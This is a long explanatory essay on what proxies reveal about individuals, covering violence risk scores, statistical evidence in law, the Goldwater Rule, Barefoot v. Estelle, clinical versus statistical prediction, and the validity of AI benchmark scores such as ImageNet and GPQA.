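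Imrey and Dawid's objection to the calculation is correct and decisive. Their defense of the precision of the group rates is less convincing. Using each category's figures alone, Hart and his co-authors could distinguish only three levels of risk. Imrey and Dawid distinguish five by fitting a smooth curve through all nine categories, and almost all nine when they also use 80% ranges. Their assumption that risk rises with the score is reasonable, but the narrower ranges depend on the shape of the curve as well as on the data. For category 9, the curve gives a range of 76 to 89%, although all nine people in that category were violent again.

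A precise rate may also be a poor reason to detain someone. Detaining everyone in category 5 would have confined 41 people who went on to be violent and 75 who did not. By the earlier rule for choosing a cut-off, this does less harm than releasing them all only if releasing a violent person is at least 1.8 times as bad as detaining a harmless one. Detaining only categories 8 and 9 would have confined 7 harmless people, but only 31 of the 192 who were violent again. An instrument also usually performs worse on new people than on the people its developers used to build it.

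Imrey and Dawid take no position on whether courts should use the scores, and they list several objections that their argument does not answer. Two instruments may classify the same person differently, a score's formula may be discriminatory, and rates from one decade or community may not hold in another. They also cite evidence that studies by an instrument's developers tend to be biased in its favour. All of these objections also apply to judgements made without statistics. A clinician who relies on experience also generalises from other people, usually without recording which ones.

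Faigman and colleagues give an example of how an expert might honestly report a score from the Classification of Violence Risk software. The software reports that between 20 and 32% of people with the same score can be expected to commit a violent act in the next several months, with a best estimate of 26%. Faigman and colleagues count this as an aid to diagnostic testimony, but every number in it describes a group, and the numbers relate to the person being assessed only through the shared score.

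### The gatecrasher

The rate among people with the same score may still be a good reason to believe something about one of them, but it sometimes seems an inadequate reason to hold that person liable. Legal philosophers have tried to explain why. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), imagined a rodeo with a thousand spectators, of whom only 499 paid. There are no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator, John, for the price of admission. A civil claim only has to be more likely true than not, and the probability that John did not pay is 50.1%. Yet hardly anyone thinks John should lose. If he did, the organisers could win the same case against all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid.

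Even if 900 of the thousand did not pay, it still seems wrong to find against John on that basis alone, although a court might well do so on the word of a witness who is right 90% of the time. If there were no other reason to think John had or had not paid, the witness's word would also make it 90% likely that he had not, so the probability cannot explain why the two cases seem different.

Judith Thomson answers in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the witness's testimony is causally connected to what John did. If the witness is right, John's climbing the fence caused the testimony. The number of other people who climbed the fence has no such connection, so a court that relied on it would be right about John only by luck. Thomson also accepts evidence that helped cause the fact in question or that shares a cause with it.

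David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher propose a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence for a claim is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. Had John paid, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence. But 899 other people would still have climbed it, and the statistical case against John would be practically unchanged. (In Cohen's original version, John's payment would have made the numbers exactly 500 and 500, so the organisers would have narrowly lost. The example works better with 900.)

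A thermometer reading passes both tests. A patient's fever causes the thermometer to show 39 degrees, and without the fever it would have shown about 37. The reading is evidence about this patient, and not merely a group statistic, even though we trust thermometers because of tests on other thermometers and other people. But if a patient with a fever has just drunk hot tea, the thermometer could show 39 degrees with or without the fever. The reading would then no longer be sensitive, though it would look the same to the doctor.

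Group membership alone can justify a degree of confidence that a person has a trait, even though the trait neither caused the membership nor affects it. About 80% of American adults have a waist of more than half their height, so a doctor who knows only that a patient is an American adult should be 80% confident that this patient does. But the patient's waist size did not make them American, and they would still be American if they were slimmer.

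Risk scores are harder to classify because a single score can mix two kinds of evidence. Past assaults may share a cause with future ones, such as a violent temper, so Thomson's test accepts that part of the score. A part that merely reflects the district where someone grew up may have no such link, and the total does not show how much came from each. The score fails the sensitivity test as evidence that the offender *will* commit violence, because it is already fixed and would have been the same if no violence had followed. Every forecast fails in this way, including a psychiatrist's, so this is little reason to object to scores in particular. The score may pass to some extent as evidence that the offender is dangerous *now*, since a calmer person would probably have had fewer past assaults to count.

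Both tests identify a real difference, but neither measures how strong the evidence is. When a condition has a low base rate, most positive results on a medical test for it can be false, even though every true positive is causally connected to the condition. A court that demanded individual evidence and ignored base rates could do much worse than one that used statistics alone.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher argue that courts need sensitivity to give people a reason to obey the law, and should not value it for its own sake. If a court would hold John liable because of what the other spectators did, he would gain nothing by paying. This incentive argument is a good reason to refuse bare statistics when the aim is to punish someone or make them pay, and it also applies to detention when people could have lowered their score by behaving better. It has little force in a clinic, where a doctor deciding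 whom to screen wants to find as much illness as possible and may reasonably start with the group in which it is most common.

Body mass index falls between the thermometer and the bare statistic. Fat adds weight, so the patient's BMI of 32 passes Thomson's test as evidence of excess fat. Whether that evidence is sensitive depends on the patient's build. A sedentary patient would probably have a BMI below 30 without the excess fat. A very muscular patient with excess fat might still be above 30 without it, in which case the doctor's conclusion would be correct, but the doctor would have reached it even if the excess fat were absent. The doctor cannot tell from the BMI alone which kind of patient this is.

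## What direct examination adds

To find out whether a patient with a BMI of 32 is sedentary or muscular, the doctor can simply look. Many professionals go further and hold that an expert who has not examined a person should not draw any conclusion about that person. Written out, their argument has three premises:

1. Examining a person yields information that no other source provides.
2. That information makes the expert's conclusion more accurate.
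3. Without it, a professional opinion is unwarranted.

The muscular rower only partly supports this argument. The doctor could also have learned of the muscle from a rowing coach, or suspected it from a waist measurement in the file. Even if examinations always made conclusions more accurate, a doctor could still be justified in saying without one that a patient probably has excess fat. To call that opinion unwarranted because an examination would be more accurate, one must also assume that only the best available method can justify an opinion, and doctors who treat an infection after a single blood test do not accept that assumption.

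Psychiatrists have argued about these premises for decades, because the American Psychiatric Association requires its members to examine a public figure before giving a professional opinion about that person.

### The Goldwater Rule

In July 1964, a week after the Republican Party nominated Senator Barry Goldwater for president, the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether he was psychologically fit for the office. Kroll and Pouncey (2016), in *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule*, report that 2,417 replied, of whom 1,189 said no, 657 said yes and 571 said they did not know enough. The cover announced that 1,189 psychiatrists considered him unfit, but they were fewer than a tenth of those asked. Psychiatrists who had never examined Goldwater called him paranoid, an "anal character" and a "dangerous lunatic". Goldwater sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $1 in compensatory damages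 and $75,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1970.

The psychiatrists disagreed so much that their replies would have been poor evidence even if they had all met Goldwater. Two picked at random from the 1,846 who gave a verdict would disagree about 46% of the time, compared with 50% if each had tossed a coin. The lack of an examination may partly explain this, but politics may too, and psychiatrists had no agreed criteria for being "psychologically fit" to be president.

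In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association included what became known as the Goldwater Rule in its first code of ethics, as Section 7.3. Under the rule, psychiatrists may share their expertise about psychiatric issues in general, but it is unethical for them to offer a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have "conducted an examination" and received "proper authorization" to speak. The wording has not changed since the 2013 edition of the code. That edition still binds all members, according to the association's *Opinions of the Ethics Committee on The Principles of Medical Ethics* (2025). Changing the wording would take a two-thirds vote of both the association's board and its assembly, according to STAT's *Psychiatrists Call for Rollback of Policy* (2018).

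The American Psychiatric Association's ethics committee interprets the rule broadly. Its March 2017 *APA Ethics Committee Opinion* stated that any comment on a person's emotions, behaviour or speech is a professional opinion if it draws on psychiatric training. So is a statement that someone has no illness. A psychiatrist who tells television viewers that a president is mentally healthy therefore breaks the rule, as does one who diagnoses a disorder.

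The committee gave three reasons for the rule. Psychiatrists evaluate people only with consent or other authorisation, such as a court order. Their method of diagnosis requires a thorough history and an examination. And patients who see psychiatrists diagnosing strangers may lose trust in their own care or feel stigmatised. Only the second reason concerns evidence. If a politician published a complete medical file and invited comment, that would remove the objection about consent but not any weakness in the evidence. A psychiatrist who could diagnose strangers perfectly from television might still do wrong by announcing the results.

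The committee permits opinions without an examination when a court authorises them, provided the psychiatrist states the method and its limitations. The court's authorisation adds no information about the person, so if such an opinion is good enough for a court, the lack of an examination does not by itself make it worthless. The committee could fairly answer that a television audience, unlike lawyers in court, cannot question the psychiatrist. That is a reason to restrict how people use an opinion formed at a distance, but it does not show that the opinion is baseless.

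Some supporters of the rule have also made exceptions for reasons unrelated to evidence. Kroll and Pouncey describe how the psychiatrist Jerrold Post told Congress in 1991 that Saddam Hussein had "malignant narcissism", a diagnosis he based on biographies and interviews with people who knew him. Richard Friedman, who opposed diagnosing American politicians from afar, defended Post's testimony and suggested the same diagnosis for Muammar Qaddafi. A duty to warn policymakers might justify speaking about a foreign dictator, but it does not make the diagnosis more likely to be correct.

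### Interviews, informants and life records

In *The Goldwater Rule* (2017), the psychologists Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam argue that the rule's scientific assumptions are dubious and that its defenders have overlooked decades of research on assessment. Lilienfeld summarises the evidence in *The role of psychiatrists in the age of Trump*. Interviews rely largely on a person's own account, which is often less valid than reports from people who know them well. Interviewers usually cannot tell when someone is managing the impression they make. When there are already plenty of data about a person's behaviour, adding an interview sometimes makes the conclusion less accurate.

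Additional information can make predictions worse, as *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) shows. In an experiment, students predicted the grades of two other students from background facts that included earlier grades, and also interviewed one of the two. Their predictions were worse for the student they had interviewed. Some interviewees secretly chose their answers by a random rule, yet the interviewers formed impressions of them just as confidently. People can apparently make sense of almost anything an interviewee says, and the resulting impression distracts them from better evidence.

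Fiedler, Oltmanns and Turkheimer (2004) also found support for using informants when they followed US Air Force recruits after basic training. The recruits' own answers about personality problems helped to predict who would leave the service early, but answers from peers who had lived alongside them for weeks predicted it better. Life records, such as employment histories and court files, can cover decades, while an interview may cover a single hour. According to Lilienfeld, people with narcissistic personality disorder tend to make good first impressions that fade over a matter of months. A single interview with them would therefore take place when their behavior is most misleading.

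In *Questioning the Goldwater Rule*, a reply to Lilienfeld and his co-authors, Davis (2018) adds that psychiatrists who interview the same patient often disagree about the diagnosis. Davis also cites a study of Canadian prisoners by Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), who found that psychopathic offenders were about two and a half times as likely as other offenders to be released early, although they did worse once out. This fits the idea that they charmed the people who decided on their release, but the study did not compare decisions made with and without an interview.

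Kroll and Pouncey point out that psychiatrists already diagnose people they have not met when they review charts for insurers, work from filmed interviews in research, and testify in malpractice cases about patients who have killed themselves. These practices show that the profession doesn't follow its own stated standard, but they don't show that the diagnoses are accurate. Medical charts also usually contain the findings of someone who did examine the patient.

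Examining a person directly does not always make an expert more accurate, and it yields unique information about some conditions but not others. A psychiatrist can hardly learn from speeches whether someone hears voices or is planning suicide, and has to ask. Arrogance or dishonesty at work may be much easier to learn about from the person's colleagues.

None of this shows that psychiatrists can diagnose politicians well. The recruits' peers filled in standard questionnaires about people they had lived with, while most of what psychiatrists know about a politician comes from staged appearances, allies and opponents. Testing such diagnoses would also require a standard to compare them with, and if that standard is an interview, the interview's errors will make the remote diagnosis look less accurate. Lilienfeld would drop the rule but thinks psychiatrists should usually keep quiet anyway,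 and should base any diagnosis they offer on observable behaviour instead of theories about childhood.

Davis finds the case about evidence compelling but would keep the rule. Davis argues that everyone is entitled to privacy about their health, and that calling a politician mentally ill as an insult harms people with mental illness. In Davis's view, psychologists with well-founded worries about a leader should take them to the legal process for judging fitness for office, where lawyers can challenge them. This defends the rule better than the association's claim about method does, because it would still hold however much remote diagnosis improved.

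### *Barefoot v. Estelle*

At a 1978 sentencing hearing in Texas, two psychiatrists testified about Thomas Barefoot, a murderer they had never examined. Barefoot had killed a police officer, and the jury could sentence him to death only if it found that he would probably commit further violence and remain a threat to society. Prosecutors described his history and conduct in a hypothetical question to the psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson. Both said such a man would probably be violent again. Grigson put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute", and Barefoot was sentenced to death.

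When the case reached the US Supreme Court as *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association filed a brief supporting Barefoot. The association argued that nobody could diagnose an antisocial personality from a hypothetical question, because only a thorough examination could rule out other diagnoses. Its more damaging objection was that psychiatrists cannot reliably predict long-term violence even with an examination. Its best estimate was that two out of three such predictions are wrong.

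The Court upheld the death sentence by six votes to three. Justice White wrote that experts commonly answer hypothetical questions, and that the association had claimed only that psychiatrists were wrong most of the time, not always. He reasoned that the defence could cross-examine the psychiatrists and call its own experts, and that jurors could decide whom to believe. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that jurors might trust a psychiatrist's certainty too much to discount it properly. Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. In 1995 the association expelled Grigson for diagnosing people without examining them and for claiming certainty about future violence.

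A study by Kozol, Boucher and Garofalo (1972) helps explain the figure of two in three. In Massachusetts, teams of psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers examined men who had committed violent, mostly sexual, crimes. Courts still released 49 men whom the teams considered dangerous, and 35% of them committed another serious assault over the next five years, compared with 8% of the 386 whom the teams considered safe. By the rule for odds, the label "dangerous" multiplied the odds of another assault by about 4.3. The label was useful, but because the base rate was only 11%, it was still wrong about nearly two-thirds of the men who received it. A prediction that raises the estimated risk from 11% to 35% might justify closer supervision after release, but it could not justify Grigson's certainty, even when made by experts who had examined the men.

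A rule against giving opinions without an examination would have kept the two psychiatrists out of Barefoot's trial, but it would not have solved the main problem. Psychiatrists who had each spent a day with Barefoot might have sounded much more convincing to the jury without being much more accurate.

The dispute about American presidents raises the same difficulty. In *Mental Health Experts Warned against the Dangers but were Silenced*, the psychiatrist Lee reproduces a journal's account of her argument that she did not diagnose Donald Trump and judged only his dangerousness, which she said can be evaluated remotely. Avoiding a diagnosis may keep a psychiatrist within the letter of the rule, though the ethics committee's broad reading suggests otherwise. It doesn't make the opinion easier to support, because the association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists could not reliably predict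 long-term dangerousness.

### Clinical judgement and statistical rules

Experts who have information about a person, from an examination or elsewhere, still have to combine it into a conclusion. Psychologists call it clinical prediction when experts weigh the information in their heads, and statistical or mechanical prediction when they apply a fixed formula or table. Paul Meehl compared the two methods in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), using about twenty studies that predicted outcomes such as success in training, relapse or return to prison. In all but one, the statistical method was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate.

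In 1965, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 psychologists and trainees to sort psychiatric patients into psychotic and neurotic by their scores on a personality questionnaire. He had 861 such profiles, each with a hospital diagnosis. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them 67%. A rule that added three of the scores, subtracted two others and compared the result with a cut-off was right 70% of the time. Unlike the rule, an expert may weigh the same score differently from one day to the next.

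*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas predicted about 10% more accurately than clinicians. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16%. More experienced clinicians did no better relative to the formulas. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the information included a clinical interview.

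Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) found a 13% advantage for statistical methods in their most rigorous set of studies of mental health practitioners. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) found a larger gap in hiring. When experts combined information about applicants in their heads, the resulting predictions correlated 0.28 with later job performance, compared with 0.44 when a formula combined the information.

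These comparisons mostly concern how to combine information, so they are not a case against examining people. A formula still needs information that someone has collected. To calculate the Apgar score, which doctors use to judge newborn babies, someone has to examine the baby, rate its heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour from 0 to 2 each, and add up the ratings. A psychiatrist's interview might likewise be more useful if the psychiatrist rated specific symptoms and let a rule weight them.

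The research also provides little evidence about cases for which no formula exists. In about half of the studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed, the two methods performed about equally well. In such cases, the formula's advantages are that it costs less and other people can check it.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which an expert should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as age and academic field. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would now predict that the professor will stay at home. The formula has no term for broken legs because too few people in its data had one.

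Examining someone can reveal a fact like this. A 90% probability that the professor will go out means odds of 9 to 1, so by the rule for odds, a new fact makes staying at home the better prediction only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out. A freshly broken leg easily meets that standard. Looking tired might be twice as common among people who stay at home. That would lower the odds to 4.5 to 1, and the formula's prediction would still be better.

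The broken leg is also unusually good evidence because nobody disputes that the leg is broken, and no psychological theory is needed to see why it would keep the professor at home. A parole officer who overrides a risk score because a prisoner seems remorseful has weaker evidence, since the officer may misread the prisoner and remorse may have little to do with reoffending.

Overriding a rule can easily do more harm than good. Suppose a psychologist reverses Goldberg's rule for 100 patients. If the psychologist chose them blindly, the rule would have been right for 70 of them, so the reversals would correct 30 mistakes and introduce 70 new ones. The reversals help only if the rule is wrong for more than half of the patients chosen. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, report that when Goldberg told judges the rule's answer and let them depart from it, their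 judgments improved, but they would have done better by always following the rule.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that had begun to test applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired people against the test's recommendation got workers who left sooner. The researchers found no sign that these workers were more productive, which might have been a reason to accept the higher turnover.

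People override rules partly because they judge rules more harshly than they judge themselves. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people who had watched a formula make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. An expert with a detailed impression of one person can also nearly always find something that makes the case look exceptional. Organisations could easily check whether overrides are justified by recording each one with its reason and then counting how often the rule would have been right.

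### Degrees of directness

In most direct examinations, an expert partly observes the target property and partly infers it. A DXA scan measures how much of two X-ray beams the body absorbs, and a computer calculates the patient's fat from that, using assumptions that include how much water lean tissue contains. A psychiatrist observes a person's words and manner in an hour-long interview and infers a disorder from them. Both the scan and the interview are measurements, and the inferences drawn from them need justification, as those drawn from BMI do.

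Some measurements are still more direct than others, in that less can go wrong between the property and the reading. A rower's muscle distorts a scan much less than it distorts BMI. Directness also depends on the question. A doctor can see the rower's muscle from across the consulting room, but can't tell by looking whether body fat is 24% or 27%. Davis mentions that James Parkinson based his 1817 account of the "shaking palsy" on six patients, one of whom he saw only from across the street. An observer at that distance can see a tremor but usually can't detect a delusion.

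Once directness is a matter of degree, an expert can ask whether a closer look is worth what it costs. With *p*, *L* and *M* standing as before for the chance of excess fat, the harm of a false label and the harm of a missed case, the doctor's better option without an examination does an average harm of (1 − *p*)*L* or *pM*, whichever is smaller. Suppose the doctor can perform an examination with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, and will act on the result. The examination is worthwhile if its cost *K*, in the same units of harm, satisfies

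$$K < \min\{(1-p)L,\; pM\} - \big[\,p(1-s)M + (1-p)(1-c)L\,\big]$$

Suppose each error does 10 units of harm and the examination is right 90% of the time, both for people with excess fat and for people without it. If the probability *p* that the patient has excess fat is 70%, the doctor's best guess does 3 units of harm on average and acting on the examination does 1. The examination therefore reduces average harm by 2 units, before counting any burden of the examination itself. If *p* is 90%, the two do equal harm, so the examination has no benefit. If *p* is 98%, acting on the examination does five times as much harm as ignoring it, because most of the patients it clears would have excess fat.

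An examination adds most when the expert is unsure and the result could change the decision. It adds little when the proxy has nearly settled the question, unless the examination is very accurate or can reveal something as decisive as a broken leg. When the patient is a rower, a glance meets both conditions and takes a few seconds, so a doctor with the patient in the room should look.

Higher stakes make an examination more valuable only if it improves the prediction. Having each psychiatrist examine Barefoot for a day would have been a small expense for Texas compared with the harm of wrongly executing him. But if examining a prisoner hardly improves a prediction of violence years ahead, the right side of the formula stays near zero or below it, however large *L* becomes. When the stakes are this high, it is better to demand stronger evidence that the predictions come true, or to stop basing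 the sentence on them.

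## What an AI benchmark score measures

The jury had to decide Thomas Barefoot's case before anyone could observe his future conduct, but anyone with access to an AI model can give it thousands of tasks and count how many it gets right. A benchmark is a standardized version of this test. In GSM8K, for example, the tasks are school math word problems, and a model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the answer key. The score is usually the average number of points per task, and public leaderboards rank models by their scores.

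A benchmark score measures how a model did on the benchmark's tasks. It becomes a proxy when someone uses it to conclude something else. For example, a company that wants software for legal research doesn't need the benchmark's questions answered, because the answers are already known. It would use the score to estimate how well the model will do on the company's own research.

Benchmarks became popular in response to vague promises. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". In the late 1980s, after years of disappointment with projects like this, the American defence research agency DARPA began judging projects by their performance on concrete problems, using data the developers had not seen. Some researchers now use scores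 from such tests to argue that a model has general abilities, which is the kind of claim DARPA wanted to avoid.

### Observed and expected error

Freiesleben and Zezulka start from two quantities. The empirical error is the average error on the tasks in the benchmark:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x*ᵢ is a question, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's answer and *y*ᵢ is the correct answer. The scoring rule ℓ gives 0 if the two answers match and 1 if they do not, so the formula gives the share of the *n* questions that the model got wrong. The expected error is the share it would get wrong if the supply of such questions were endless:

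$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),\, Y)\big]$$

𝔼 stands for the average over every question *X* and correct answer *Y* that could have been in the test. Only the empirical error can be observed. It is a good estimate of the expected error if the test questions were not used in building the model, were drawn independently at random from one population, and are numerous enough.

The number of questions needed depends on the claim. If a model scores 90% on 198 questions, the 95% range for its expected score is about 86% to 94%, so another model that scores 92% may be no better. With the same score on 10,000 questions, the range would extend less than one point either side of 90%. Drawing questions at random is harder than getting enough of them, because nobody has a list of all possible legal questions.

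An average also doesn't show which questions a model missed. Two models that both score 80% may miss entirely different questions, and a mistake in the answer key lowers the score of every model that answers that question correctly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore proposes that testers publish each response along with the total, and presents an archive of more than 10 million responses from 444 models.

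### From a score to a decision

Suppose a model scores 85% on a benchmark of legal questions and a law firm wants to act on that. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who adapt Kane's approach to validity, would divide the firm's reasoning into steps and attach conditions to each:

| Inference | What the firm concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would get about 85% of new questions of this kind right | The questions are independent of the model, drawn at random from one population, and numerous |
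| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other legal benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data, and scores under one scoring rule are informative about scores under others |
| Conceptualisation | It is good at legal research | The tasks capture the essentials of legal research, the data cover its main varieties, and the scoring rule reflects what counts as doing it well |
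| Decision | The firm should use it | The rule for acting on the score reflects the benefits and costs, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

These conditions are sufficient, but a firm may sometimes need only weaker ones. Kane treated extrapolation and conceptualisation as one step. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate them because they need different evidence. The firm can check an extrapolation by running the model on another benchmark. But if every benchmark supplies the relevant cases and asks only how they apply, testing on them won't show whether the model can find the cases. The firm has to recognise for itself that legal research includes finding them.

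Deciding whether to use an AI system for legal research requires information that no benchmark contains, namely how much harm each kind of error does. A client may lose the case if the system misses a binding precedent, while an irrelevant citation may waste ten minutes. A scoring rule that deducts one point for either error treats them as equally bad.

### ImageNet, recreated

ImageNet is a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Between 2010 and 2015 the lowest reported error rate in its annual challenge fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, and researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked the scores by building the test again. They took new photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid labellers the original instructions, and assembled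 10,000 images. They then ran existing models on them. These are some of the results, where a model is right only if its first choice is the correct label:

| Model | Original test | Recreated test | Rank, original to recreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 to 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 to 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 to 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 to 44 |
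| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 to 64 |

Scores fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. (In relative terms the fall was often larger: AlexNet lost 12.5 points, or 22% of its original score.) Chance could explain only about one point with so many images. Another suspect was adaptation, since researchers had been adjusting their models to the old test images for years. But then the newest models should have lost the most, and in fact the better a model's original score, the less it tended to lose. A straight line describes the relation well:

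$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder than the originals. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. Small choices about which photographs to include had moved the scores by more than ten points, even though the team was trying to copy the original test. A model's accuracy at recognising objects therefore depends on which pictures are used to test it.

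The ranking survived because harder images lowered all the models' scores to a similar degree. A score carries over to a new test only if nothing that affects performance changes much, whereas a ranking can survive large changes as long as they do not favour some models over others. Later work suggests that image classifiers often meet this weaker requirement. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study in which 16 ImageNet models kept nearly the same order on other image-classification tasks. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which methods are better, but not about how often a model will be wrong.

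Rankings are less trustworthy near the top, where models' scores are close together. NASNet, which had been only 0.4 points behind PNASNet, went from fourth to first. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams built models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. When researchers resampled the test data, a different model won at predicting school grades more than half the time.

A ranking also can't show whether any of the models is good enough. A law firm can use a ranking to choose one of five models, but to decide whether to let the best of them work unsupervised, it needs the error rate, which changed when the pictures changed.

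Even a stable error rate would depend on what counts as an error. Each ImageNet photograph has one official label, although about 20% could plausibly have several. A model was counted as right in the ImageNet challenge if that label was among its five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph of a dog sitting in a street, labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan is counted as right. One that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier is counted as wrong, even though its guesses are far more sensible.

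### The review of 445 benchmarks

ImageNet at least had a well-documented task. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how carefully researchers design benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI model that produces text. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, dating from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened these down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the remainder, kept 445, and answered the same set of questions about each:

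| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark is supposed to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares results with other benchmarks for something similar | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
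| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most specialists would accept. A second expert read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately with the first (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so differences of a few points between these percentages mean little.

Even a reasonable choice of questions can make a test less informative. In one of the review's examples, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. People who write such exams choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on these questions would be a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

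In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) infer from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". The charge of overselling seems fair. The review doesn't establish that many are "largely useless", because a paper that reports no evidence of validity may still describe a test that works, and nobody has shown that the other 46.6% fail. Some benchmarks have been extremely useful. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that predict the structure of proteins. These models had far outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark called CASP, whose task was very close to the one biologists wanted done, so success on it needed little interpretation.

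### GPQA as evidence of reasoning

Treating a test score as a measure of "reasoning" requires a great deal of interpretation. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the use of scores on narrow tests, such as graduate-level exam questions, to support claims about general reasoning. GPQA is one such test. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. People with or pursuing doctorates in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, after spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

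Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Choosing questions this way guarantees that those experts score well and those non-experts score badly, which makes it easy to misread a comparison between a model and people. A model's score on the subset also can't be compared with the experts' 65%, which is for the full set of questions.

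When GPQA came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on its Diamond subset. If the model either solved a question or picked one of the four options at random, it solved only about 19% of the questions and guessed right on a quarter of the rest. Scores have risen a lot since then, and luck now explains very little of them. In *Theoria* (2026), an AI system answered 59 of 65 Diamond questions correctly.

But a right answer is only a letter from A to D. Like Sue's solution to the puzzle about parakeets, it could have come from working the problem out, from remembering a similar one, or from noticing that three of the options look wrong. *Theoria* offers a way to look behind the letter. The system tries to set out its reasoning in steps that a checker can verify, and declines to certify the answer if it cannot:

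| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 33 | 1 | 34 |
| Not certified | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Total | 59 | 6 | 65 |

The system answered 59 of 65 questions correctly, but only 56% of those right answers came with reasoning that passed the check. The other 26 should not be called guesses, because the system got 84% of its uncertified answers right and blind guessing would have gotten about a quarter right. The checker certified all seven questions in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry, where multi-step syntheses are hard to write out formally. The 26 answers might therefore reflect sound chemical reasoning that the checker could not handle, or a good memory for chemistry, and the score would be the same in either case.

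A high GPQA score is good evidence that a model will answer similar questions correctly, but much weaker evidence that it reasons. Salaudeen and colleagues make the same distinction for a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It is reasonable to infer that the model can also do textbook linear algebra exercises, but concluding that it has the mathematical reasoning of a human expert requires much more evidence.

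### Whether ability claims need a theory

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a test can be useful even if it doesn't measure reasoning. Evaluators can use a system's score on Olympiad problems to predict how it will do on textbook exercises, without claiming anything about an underlying ability. They can then check the prediction by giving the system those exercises. On this view, it is enough to specify the intended use clearly and provide evidence that is strong enough for the gap between the test and that use.

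Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that an approach centred on inferences and uses does not sufficiently explain what a test measures. People who hear that a model "reasons well" expect it to have the abilities of a person who reasons well, including ones that nobody tested. To justify saying that a model reasons well, researchers need the kind of nomological network that Cronbach and Meehl proposed for psychological tests.

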